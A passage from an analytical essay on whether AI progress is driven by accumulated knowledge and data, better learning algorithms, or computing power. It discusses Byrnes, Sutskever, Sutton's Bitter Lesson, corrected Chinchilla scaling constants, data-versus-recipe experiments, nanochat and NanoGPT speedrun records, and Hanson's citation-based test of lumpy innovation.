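Byrnes traces most of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layout. He thinks it starts out random and learns everything, from seeing to running a company, in much the same way. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes believes that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that their developers make up for the lack with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

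Byrnes expects researchers to find such a method eventually, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that training an AI with it to human level would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading language model of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new AI would need less than 2 × 10^22. Ten of the data-centre chips he has in mind, running at full speed, can together do roughly 10^16 operations a second and would finish within about three weeks. Once the method could do anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), an essay mainly about the sources of past gains, he adds that such an AI's abilities would not depend on training data the way language models' abilities do.

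In Byrnes's view, general intelligence is the ability to figure out things one doesn't know, so he doesn't expect the AI to know everything from the start. He thinks that if nothing in its training had mentioned cryptocurrency, the AI would spend a day reading about it and trying out the code, and then understand it better than any human expert.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely stay undiscovered for long, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. A recent result in mathematics is a bigger problem for his view. He expected language models to remain research aids, much like code editors, and he saw existing human knowledge as a natural limit for systems that learn by imitating text. In mathematics, AI has exceeded that limit.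 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress, although the AI combined ideas already in the literature. That system may owe much to reinforcement learning, so the result is weaker evidence of what imitation alone can do.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Byrnes expects all this to happen too suddenly. Greenblatt thinks a clumsy version of the new method would come first, and developers would run it on their largest clusters, probably combined with language models and trained on as much human data as possible. He therefore expects someone to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He adds that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language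 models work, yet researchers took many years to develop them. This seems right, and it makes Byrnes's 30 person-years look very optimistic. The objection counts against the idea that a better algorithm would arrive all at once, but not against the idea that it could replace much of the data.

### Sutskever on generalization

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a similar diagnosis. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn on one task helps them too little on others. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version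 of the first. They do well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about it, bring back the original bug.

Sutskever thinks people probably have a better general way of learning than AI does. He accepts that evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so well, since our ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

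The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity or a talent for language, and students learn them from courses that teachers have improved over generations. Sutskever himself says that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the human advantage would come from compute.

He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring gains but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Patel went further in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), crediting recent gains mainly to more and better data and doubting that models had become much better at learning from a given amount of it. If Patel is right, a better learning method may be the largest improvement still available, because developers have barely begun to make gains of that kind.

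Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, changing the weights in much bigger steps than usual, in the hope that the networks settle on general solutions as brains seem to. This is still a hypothesis about why brains learn well. To support it, a network trained this way would have to beat a conventional one trained on the same data.

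### Facts that nobody can deduce

Even a perfect learner cannot deduce an arbitrary fact. A random seven-digit telephone number is one of ten million possibilities, so any learner, however intelligent, needs at least 23 bits of information to identify it, and about 230,000 bits to identify a list of 10,000 such numbers. Twenty good observations can pick out one theory in a million, but the same arithmetic sets a minimum on how much information a learner needs.

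A lot of useful knowledge is more like the telephone list than the law of gravity. A doctor has to know which drugs interact badly, a lawyer what the courts in one country have decided, and a mechanic which part of a certain engine tends to fail. Some of these facts follow from deeper principles, but many depend on accidents of evolution, politics or manufacturing. If most skilled work consists of such details, even a brilliant newcomer will do it badly at first.

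Sutskever accepts this. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows very little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Like Byrnes's AI with its day of reading, it doesn't need to know every fact in advance, because it can look things up and practise. Current AI systems often look things up too, but Sutskever's student would need fewer examples to turn what it read into a skill.

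A learner can look something up only if someone has written it down where the learner can reach it. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) lists full digitization of the necessary sources as one sign that a historical problem suits AI. Many sources are not digitized, and much practical knowledge has never been written down. The learner then has to ask people or run experiments. A better learner would choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them, but it could not shorten a five-year drug trial to a week.

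The reply therefore works best where records are good or experiments are quick, as in programming. A better algorithm could make up for a great deal of missing knowledge in such fields. But even Sutskever's 15-year-old would learn slowly in a field where the facts are unrecorded and take a long time to discover.

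## The case that computing power sets the pace for both

According to both the knowledge view and the algorithm view, AI lacks something people still have to collect or invent. According to a third view, good ideas and usable data are mostly available already, but people can't exploit them until computers are cheap enough. Robin Hanson, who otherwise stresses accumulated knowledge, wrote in 2014 that advances in hardware seem to drive most software innovation. He offered this as an impression, without figures.

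Image recognition is a fairly good example. By 1989 convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, could read handwritten digits. They became the dominant method in computer vision only after 2012, when a much larger one, running on two graphics cards made for gaming, easily won a contest to label photographs. The main idea was more than 20 years old by the time hardware could run it at that scale. But the winning network also learned from about 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, and nobody had assembled a collection like that until 2009. Without it, cheaper hardware would probably not have been enough.

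### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton makes the best-known argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he finds that general methods that can use more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in what people know about a problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats computing power as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge, which helps at first, but the gains later level off. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. A trick that halves the computation a program needs then gives the same gain as waiting two years, and after ten years the same budget buys 32 times as much computation.

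Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had worked on programs that used people's understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. The same pattern had already appeared in a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, where statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

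Like the failure of Cyc, these cases count much more against writing knowledge into a program by hand than against knowledge that a program learns. Modern speech recognizers, as Sutton notes, learn from huge training sets, and those sets are accumulated knowledge too. The winning programs also kept some knowledge from their designers. The chess program that beat Kasparov had a library of openings and a way of scoring positions that its engineers had worked out with grandmasters. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

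Sutton still sees a role for algorithms. He singles out search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation, and objects only to building people's own discoveries into them. His claim is also about the long run, whereas a laboratory deciding how to spend this year's budget can't wait a decade for prices to fall, and its rivals will benefit from the same price cuts. Cheaper computing may well explain why the whole field advances, but it doesn't help a laboratory much in choosing between better data and better methods today.

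### The scaling law for language models

Pachocki thinks that progress in training language models to compress text is the key to understanding how AI advances. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress better are also more capable. It compared the average scores of 31 public models on 12 benchmarks with the number of bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. Among the general-purpose models, the correlation was about −0.93, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The models differed in compute, data and design, so the correlation can't show which of these made some models more capable than others.

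A scaling law gives the loss to expect from a model of a given size after training on a given amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited text. It stays above zero because many different words could follow a phrase like "I ordered a". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they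 shrink as N and D grow.

The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 runs from the colours of the points in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too coarsely, and that the program doing the original fit had stopped too early. Without the rounding, the original formula was

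L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

and the corrected one is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. With ten times the parameters, the second term falls to 0.0366 and the loss to 1.929. With ten times the data instead, the third term falls to 0.0324 and the loss to 1.931.

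| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss, corrected constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 1.929 | 1.875 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 1.931 | 1.852 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10× | 1.921 | 1.854 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.886 | 1.806 |

The curve-fitting mistake made data look like the bottleneck. With the original constants, ten times the data helps clearly more than ten times the parameters, and the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, the two help almost equally, and the best ratio is about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the advice to increase parameters and tokens at the same rate and found that it holds up well.

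That advice applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Its developers accepted less efficient training because a small model is cheaper to run.

Compute doesn't appear in the formula. It matters because it allows a model to have more parameters and process more tokens, but it can't supply text that nobody has. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the last row of the table. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion. One large public pool of web text holds 240 trillion before any filtering. In 2022 most large models used about 300 billion tokens, so it was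 reasonable to assume that there would be enough text as compute grew. That assumption is much less safe for a run a hundred times larger than today's, unless synthetic data or better methods make up the shortfall.

### What steady gains show about insight

Each tenfold increase in compute, divided evenly between parameters and data, removes about a third of the avoidable loss, the part above E. Starting from Chinchilla, three such increases would lower the loss by 0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023. The third requires a hundred times as much additional compute as the first. Developers can plan around these returns, but further gains quickly become expensive.

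This regularity counts against the idea that AI progress has to wait for a sudden insight. The loss kept falling as researchers trained larger versions of much the same design on more text, whereas one might expect the gains to stop if a crucial idea were missing. Anyone who shares Hanson's doubt that a few very powerful insights remain undiscovered can cite the large gains that ordinary scaling has produced without them.

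More compute can bring progress without a new idea, but it doesn't follow that a new idea would bring little. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curve to one family of models, so we can't tell from it whether a different algorithm would have a better curve. A small test could also miss a better algorithm. Suppose a new method leaves twice as much avoidable loss as the usual one at 10^19 FLOP, but removes 44% of it with each tenfold increase in compute, where the usual method removes 34%. The new method would overtake the usual one only at a little over 10^23 FLOP, so someone who could only run the test at 10^19 would reject it.

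Forecasts from the curve also become more uncertain the further they go beyond the pilot runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, and a change in the data or the training method can shift the curve itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and used it to predict the larger ones, which were up to 50 times the size. The predictions became worse as the gap in size grew. The largest runs in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and recent frontier runs have used about 30,000 times as much.

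Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be overall after pretraining, but even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which specific abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score tasks. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but on a chart of correct answers the ability seems to appear suddenly. Better scoring removes some of these jumps, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that task performance is hard to extrapolate even with carefully chosen measures.

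Average loss can hide an important change too. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a model's probability for the right token there rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Its average loss falls by only about 0.002, far less than the 0.053 drop from a tenfold increase in compute. A real insight into reasoning could therefore barely alter the loss curve. The curve's smoothness is decent evidence against a sudden jump in prediction, but much weaker evidence against one in what a system can do.

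### The same compute with a worse design or worse text

Compute doesn't set the pace by itself, since developers with the same amount of compute don't get roughly equal models. In the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's site, newer text and newer training recipes each improved models as much as a severalfold increase in compute. Older kinds of network also gain less from large amounts of compute than Transformers do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training made models with similar training compute perform very differently.

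A worse architecture and a worse corpus harm a model in different ways. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, with the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, whatever their size and amount of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that, on a fixed corpus, models with the same loss have similar abilities even when their architectures differ. If so, a worse architecture mostly raises the compute needed to reach each level of ability, and a developer with enough compute could in principle make up for it.

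Compute can't make up for a bad corpus in the same way, because the corpus determines how much capability a low loss reflects. A model trained only on weather reports could predict them extremely well and still be unable to write a program. Conversely, Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable.

The corpus may matter less for the best balance between parameters and text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contrasts two of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of the best model size for a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP: 40 billion parameters for one collection of web text and 73 billion for another. But the 40 billion estimate comes from the faulty fit. The corrected constants give about 72 billion, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

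Supporters of the compute view can reply that computing power also sets the pace at which people find better designs and better text, because researchers need it to train models for comparing designs, to filter the web and to generate synthetic data. This is a good reply, and it explains why so many improvements come from organizations with large clusters. But anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the ideas and the data were already there. The training runs in the Patel-site experiment were so small that many groups could easily have afforded them in 2019. If the recipes and text collections of 2025 had existed then, somebody would have used them at that scale. People still had to invent the recipes and work out which text was worth keeping, even if they needed bigger computers to do it.

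## How much measured progress came from data and how much from algorithms

Several groups have tried to estimate how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from better text. In the best-known early estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. They gathered mostly published results for 231 models, which measured how well each model predicted text from either Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

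They fitted the scaling law for loss to these results, with one addition. In place of the number of parameters N, they used an "effective" number that grows at a constant rate g from a starting year Y0 to the model's year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y0))

They treated the number of tokens the same way. If a 2023 model beat a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula attributed the difference to the seven years between them. The best-fitting growth rates gave a halving time of 8.4 months.

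The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over nine years, a halving every 14.3 months cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 190, and a halving every 4.5 months cuts it by a factor of about 17 million. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a factor of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, though they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data.

The estimate also counts cleaner text and any other improvement over time as algorithmic progress, because the formula includes only a model's size, the amount of text and the year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of better use of data.

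They attribute 60% to 95% of the gains to compute scaling, but part of that share also reflects data, because training a model on more text uses more compute. In their comparison of a 2012 network with GPT-3, 49% of the gain came from more parameters, 32% from more tokens and 17% from getting more out of each token. By that count, about half the gain involved data in some way. The 17% is especially uncertain, because they could hardly tell from the results whether the yearly improvement came from better use of parameters or of text.

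Ho has since become more doubtful about such estimates. They are calculated as if all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time, and Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho still guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, though the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 50. A tenfold yearly fall would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suspects that much of it came from better data, along with a few improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

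Comparisons between individual models have the same problem. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an essay by Steven Byrnes, notes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to match them on a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions. The commenter found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained this. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books, but that better tuning or private methods could also explain the gap.

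The answer also depends on which models one compares. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains in benchmark scores among scaling, progress shared by all developers, and each firm's own advantages. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, scaling alone explained more than the whole gain. But among the smallest models to reach a fairly low score, the compute needed fell about fiftyfold, and shared progress and firms' own advantages contributed about equally to the drop. Those advantages could be private data or methods.

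### The earlier split for image recognition

Ho and colleagues' method came from image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had fitted a similar formula to results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They divided the credit for progress using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose an old model makes 10 errors, and a new one with more compute and a better design makes 4. Adding the compute first might cut the errors from 10 to 6, leaving the design to remove 2 more. Adding the design first might cut them from 10 to 7, leaving the compute to remove 3 more. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so compute gets credit for removing 3.5 errors and the design for removing 2.5.

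Epoch AI sums up the result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. "Data" here means the number of images, so a better-chosen set of images would count as an algorithmic gain. More data could also contribute little on ImageNet because many entrants trained on the same images. ResNet-50, for example, trained on no more images than AlexNet, the 2012 winner, so none of its improvement could come from a larger dataset. We can therefore infer little from the 10% figure about fields like language modelling, where developers can choose their own training text.

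### Old and new recipes on old and new text

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* had proposed a more direct way to separate data from algorithms, by changing one and holding the other fixed. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did this in the experiment they published on Patel's site in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes began with GPT-2's and ended with that of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published their whole method. Over those years researchers changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the way a model represents the position of each word, and much else. The collections began with OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, and ended with UltraFineWeb, a far larger selection of web text.

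Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from its own training collection. They couldn't compare losses across collections because some text is easier to predict, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

They plotted the test score against compute for the old collection and the new one, then found the smallest budget at which the new collection matched the old one's score at a given budget. The compute multiplier is the old collection's budget divided by the new one's. The multiplier of 12.0 for data at 10^19 FLOP means that a model with the new text needed about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score the old text gave at 10^19 FLOP. With the new recipe, whose multiplier was 3.7, it needed about 2.7 × 10^18.

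If these savings were independent, changing both would cut the compute needed by 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 a year, which is only about 15 over six years. The savings must therefore overlap. Assuming that both multipliers start from the 2019 recipe and text, the credit depends heavily on which change comes first:

| | New text first | New recipe first |
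|---|---|---|
| Saving from text | 12.0 | about 4 |
| Saving from recipe | about 1.25 | 3.7 |
| Both together | about 15 | about 15 |

Data accounts for more of the measured progress in either order, but by a wide margin in one and barely in the other. This is consistent with the finding that separate effects for recipe and data explain 88% of the variation in test scores at a single compute budget. Compute savings can overlap even when effects on scores roughly add up, because the curves of score against compute are not parallel straight lines.

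### How far the twelvefold gain carries

The size of the data gain depends on the tests. One of the collections, the Pile, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and court opinions, and Patel and Han think most of that text didn't help with general questions in English. A test of legal knowledge might well have reversed the result, so the twelvefold gain partly reflects how well the text suits these particular tests. Easy tests can also make better algorithms look less valuable, because an old design can pass them with a moderate increase in compute. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that moving from an easy target to a hard one could change the estimated pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

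Patel and Han's models were also tiny by current standards, and it isn't obvious whether data would matter more or less at a larger scale. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so careful filtering helps it a lot, whereas a large model can probably train on mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

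But a larger run would also need more text than OpenWebText contains. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 58 billion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times. At that scale, the amount of text would matter as well as its quality.

Some evidence comes from larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study that compared web collections at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers who ran the study reported that their new collection made training ten times as efficient, but most of the older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Large gains from data therefore seem possible well above Patel and Han's scale, though not to be expected from every new collection.

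A saving at one compute budget also doesn't show whether the benefit would persist at larger ones. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes curation that speeds up learning at a limited budget from curation that brings a genuine advance. If better text only speeds up learning, a developer with enough compute could reach the same performance using worse text. A collection may also look good only under the settings used to test it, so *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) warns against comparing datasets under one fixed training configuration. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate, which they considered the most important setting, but say that their limited tuning makes the recipe multipliers more uncertain than the error bars suggest.

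The experiment probably also underestimates the contribution of algorithms, because it can't measure the benefit of methods that keep very large training runs from failing. A method that lets a laboratory use 100 times as much compute would have a multiplier of about 1 in a comparison of small runs that work without it. A study of real models would attribute the resulting improvement to compute.

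Data's share of the gains also depends on the starting year. Every recipe in the experiment is a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out any gain from the switch to that design. Gundlach and colleagues studied 2012 to 2023, which includes the switch. Using small experiments, extrapolation and other researchers' estimates, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain without any improvement in data. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger. Even if better data explained all of that remaining factor of 6.5, it would make up less than a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply. Data can therefore account for most of the gains since 2019 but only a small part of those since 2012.

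Past data gains may also be hard to repeat, because there is a limit to how much better the same archive of web pages can be sorted. Patel and Han did not test reinforcement learning, synthetic data or material written by experts, and the last two would have to supply much of any further gain from data.

### Training GPT-2 again for $73

OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model trained in about three hours on eight newer chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He used *nanochat*, a small open program for training language models.

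That is a reduction of about 600 times in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly divides this into four factors, which multiply to 600. The last column converts them to shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Optimization for the particular machines | 2.5 | 14% |
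| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor comes from an estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years. The learning-algorithm factor covers changes to the network and the optimizer since the Transformer. "Optimization" here means making the same calculation run faster, for example by moving data around a chip more efficiently. For data, Byrnes points out that GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from educational text that people had selected far more carefully.

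Data is the largest factor, but it accounts for less than half of the saving when cheaper hardware is excluded. Byrnes presents the numbers as a plausible story that he had not checked in detail, so they don't establish that data mattered most. The data factor also depends heavily on the hardware estimate. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that computation per dollar rose about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. With Byrnes's other two factors unchanged, that would leave a factor of only about 4.4 for data.

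The optimization factor is also uncertain. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no large improvement over time. Byrnes accepted this evidence when he revised his essay. He thinks engineers do a great deal of optimization just to keep that percentage from falling as clusters grow. The nanochat run used a single machine, though, so it avoided most of the problems of a large cluster.

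Nanochat's list of records allows a cleaner comparison because it shows what changed each time. By February 2026, changes to the training program had cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, switching to a different text collection cut it to 2.02 hours. An AI agent then found further changes to the program, and Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives a later record of 1.65 hours. The single change of text made training 1.37 times as fast, and all the other changes together made it about 1.35 times as fast. The figure for the text is slightly too high, because the run with the new text stopped closer to the target score than the one before it.

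### Contests with the data fixed

In a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants can't improve the text. They train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. From May 2024 to March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of about 31.

Gundlach spreads this gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets a factor of about 1.6 a year. Counting only the time since the contest began would give more than a sixfold gain each year, but the contest started with a design close to GPT-2's, and many early records came from adding improvements that researchers had already published. He also estimates that almost all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic, while faster software contributed a factor of about 1.1. Changes to the network's architecture made the largest contribution.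 AI tools estimated the arithmetic and sorted the records into categories, so the details are approximate.

The gain is much bigger than the factor of 3.7 that Patel and Han found for recipes over a similar period, partly because entrants tuned their methods to one small model and one target. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Yet Gundlach found that the speedup was only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the size. And Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. This is good evidence that 3.7 understates what better methods could do at small scale, since a standard recipe contains only what its developers chose to adopt, which may be much less than a determined search can find.

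The speedrun can't measure the gain from better text, so Gundlach estimated it separately. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens in training. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text, and the largest with fewer than 30 billion. These results suggest that each token of the newer text was three to ten times as useful as a token of GPT-2's text.

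But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, perhaps ten, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. OpenAI probably also trained the smallest model on far more text than was efficient for its size. Gundlach thinks better text alone made training only two to four times as efficient and the rest of the gain came from using text better, so he doubts that most progress has come from data. However, repetition can't explain Patel and Han's twelvefold gain, because their runs were too small to exhaust even the 2019 collection. Their newer text and different tests more likely explain the gap.

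How often to repeat a text and how large a model to train on it are decisions about method, even though the resulting savings are counted as coming from data. If OpenAI had collected more pages of the same quality in 2019 and trained on each one only once, it could have trained GPT-2 for much less. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialized tests such as FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems.

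## Whether a few large ideas account for most algorithmic progress

Robin Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeoff rests on his claim that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that little progress comes from a few large advances. Eliezer Yudkowsky offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI is an exception. Hanson replied that one big gain shouldn't much change estimates of how common big gains are, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how often they happen. He added that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

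### A test with citations

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning depends much more on a few large advances than progress in other fields does. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so if it did, a few machine learning papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. Citations seemed to be about equally concentrated in every field, and Hanson predicted that machine learning would be no exception.

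The idea that citations are distributed alike in all fields goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), which found that the differences between fields mostly disappear once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan tested this in 184 fields in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and found only limited support. If the distributions were the same, about 10% of each field's papers would be among the top 10% overall. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. The fields looked much more alike without uncited papers, so Hanson's premise is roughly right for cited papers.

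Nobody seems to have run his test exactly as he described, but Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. For each year, they calculated a Gini coefficient for citations to computer-science papers. The coefficient is 0 if every cited paper receives equally many citations and close to 1 if one paper receives nearly all of them. It stayed near 0.60 until 2017, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

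This is some evidence against Hanson's prediction, but it compares computer science only with its own past, not with other fields. The rise could also come from crowding. Lu and colleagues found that more than half of all moves between subfields of computer science led into AI, and many researchers working on the same topic will cite the same papers even if those papers are no bigger an advance than earlier ones. Citations in computer science were also very unequal before deep learning took over. According to *The skewness of computer science* (2009), the top 7% of journal articles collected more than half of the citations.

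Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea improved AI. Bela reports that a 2016 paper on residual networks came first in *Nature*'s list of the most-cited papers of this century. The paper that introduced the Transformer came seventh, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and Transformers use the same shortcuts throughout, so we can't tell from the ranking which paper contributed more to today's models.

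Reputation also affects citations, though probably not by much. *Beyond Content* (2025) examined 17,942 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that knowing the authors' place in their collaboration network reduced the error in predicting citations by 2.4% to 4.8%. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because companies have good reason to hide their best methods and nobody can cite an unpublished one. Hanson himself noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. If the best paper in every field got 5,000 citations and the tenth-best got 500, citations would look equally concentrated everywhere, however lumpy the progress behind them. Measuring how much compute each idea saves is more informative.

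### What attention does

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and summarizes what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at every step. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose learned gates control how much of the old summary is kept at each update.

This design has two weaknesses. Information from the first word of a 1,000-word text has to survive 999 updates to help with the last word. Each update also needs the result of the previous one, so the training program can't do them at the same time. That wastes most of the power of graphics chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once.

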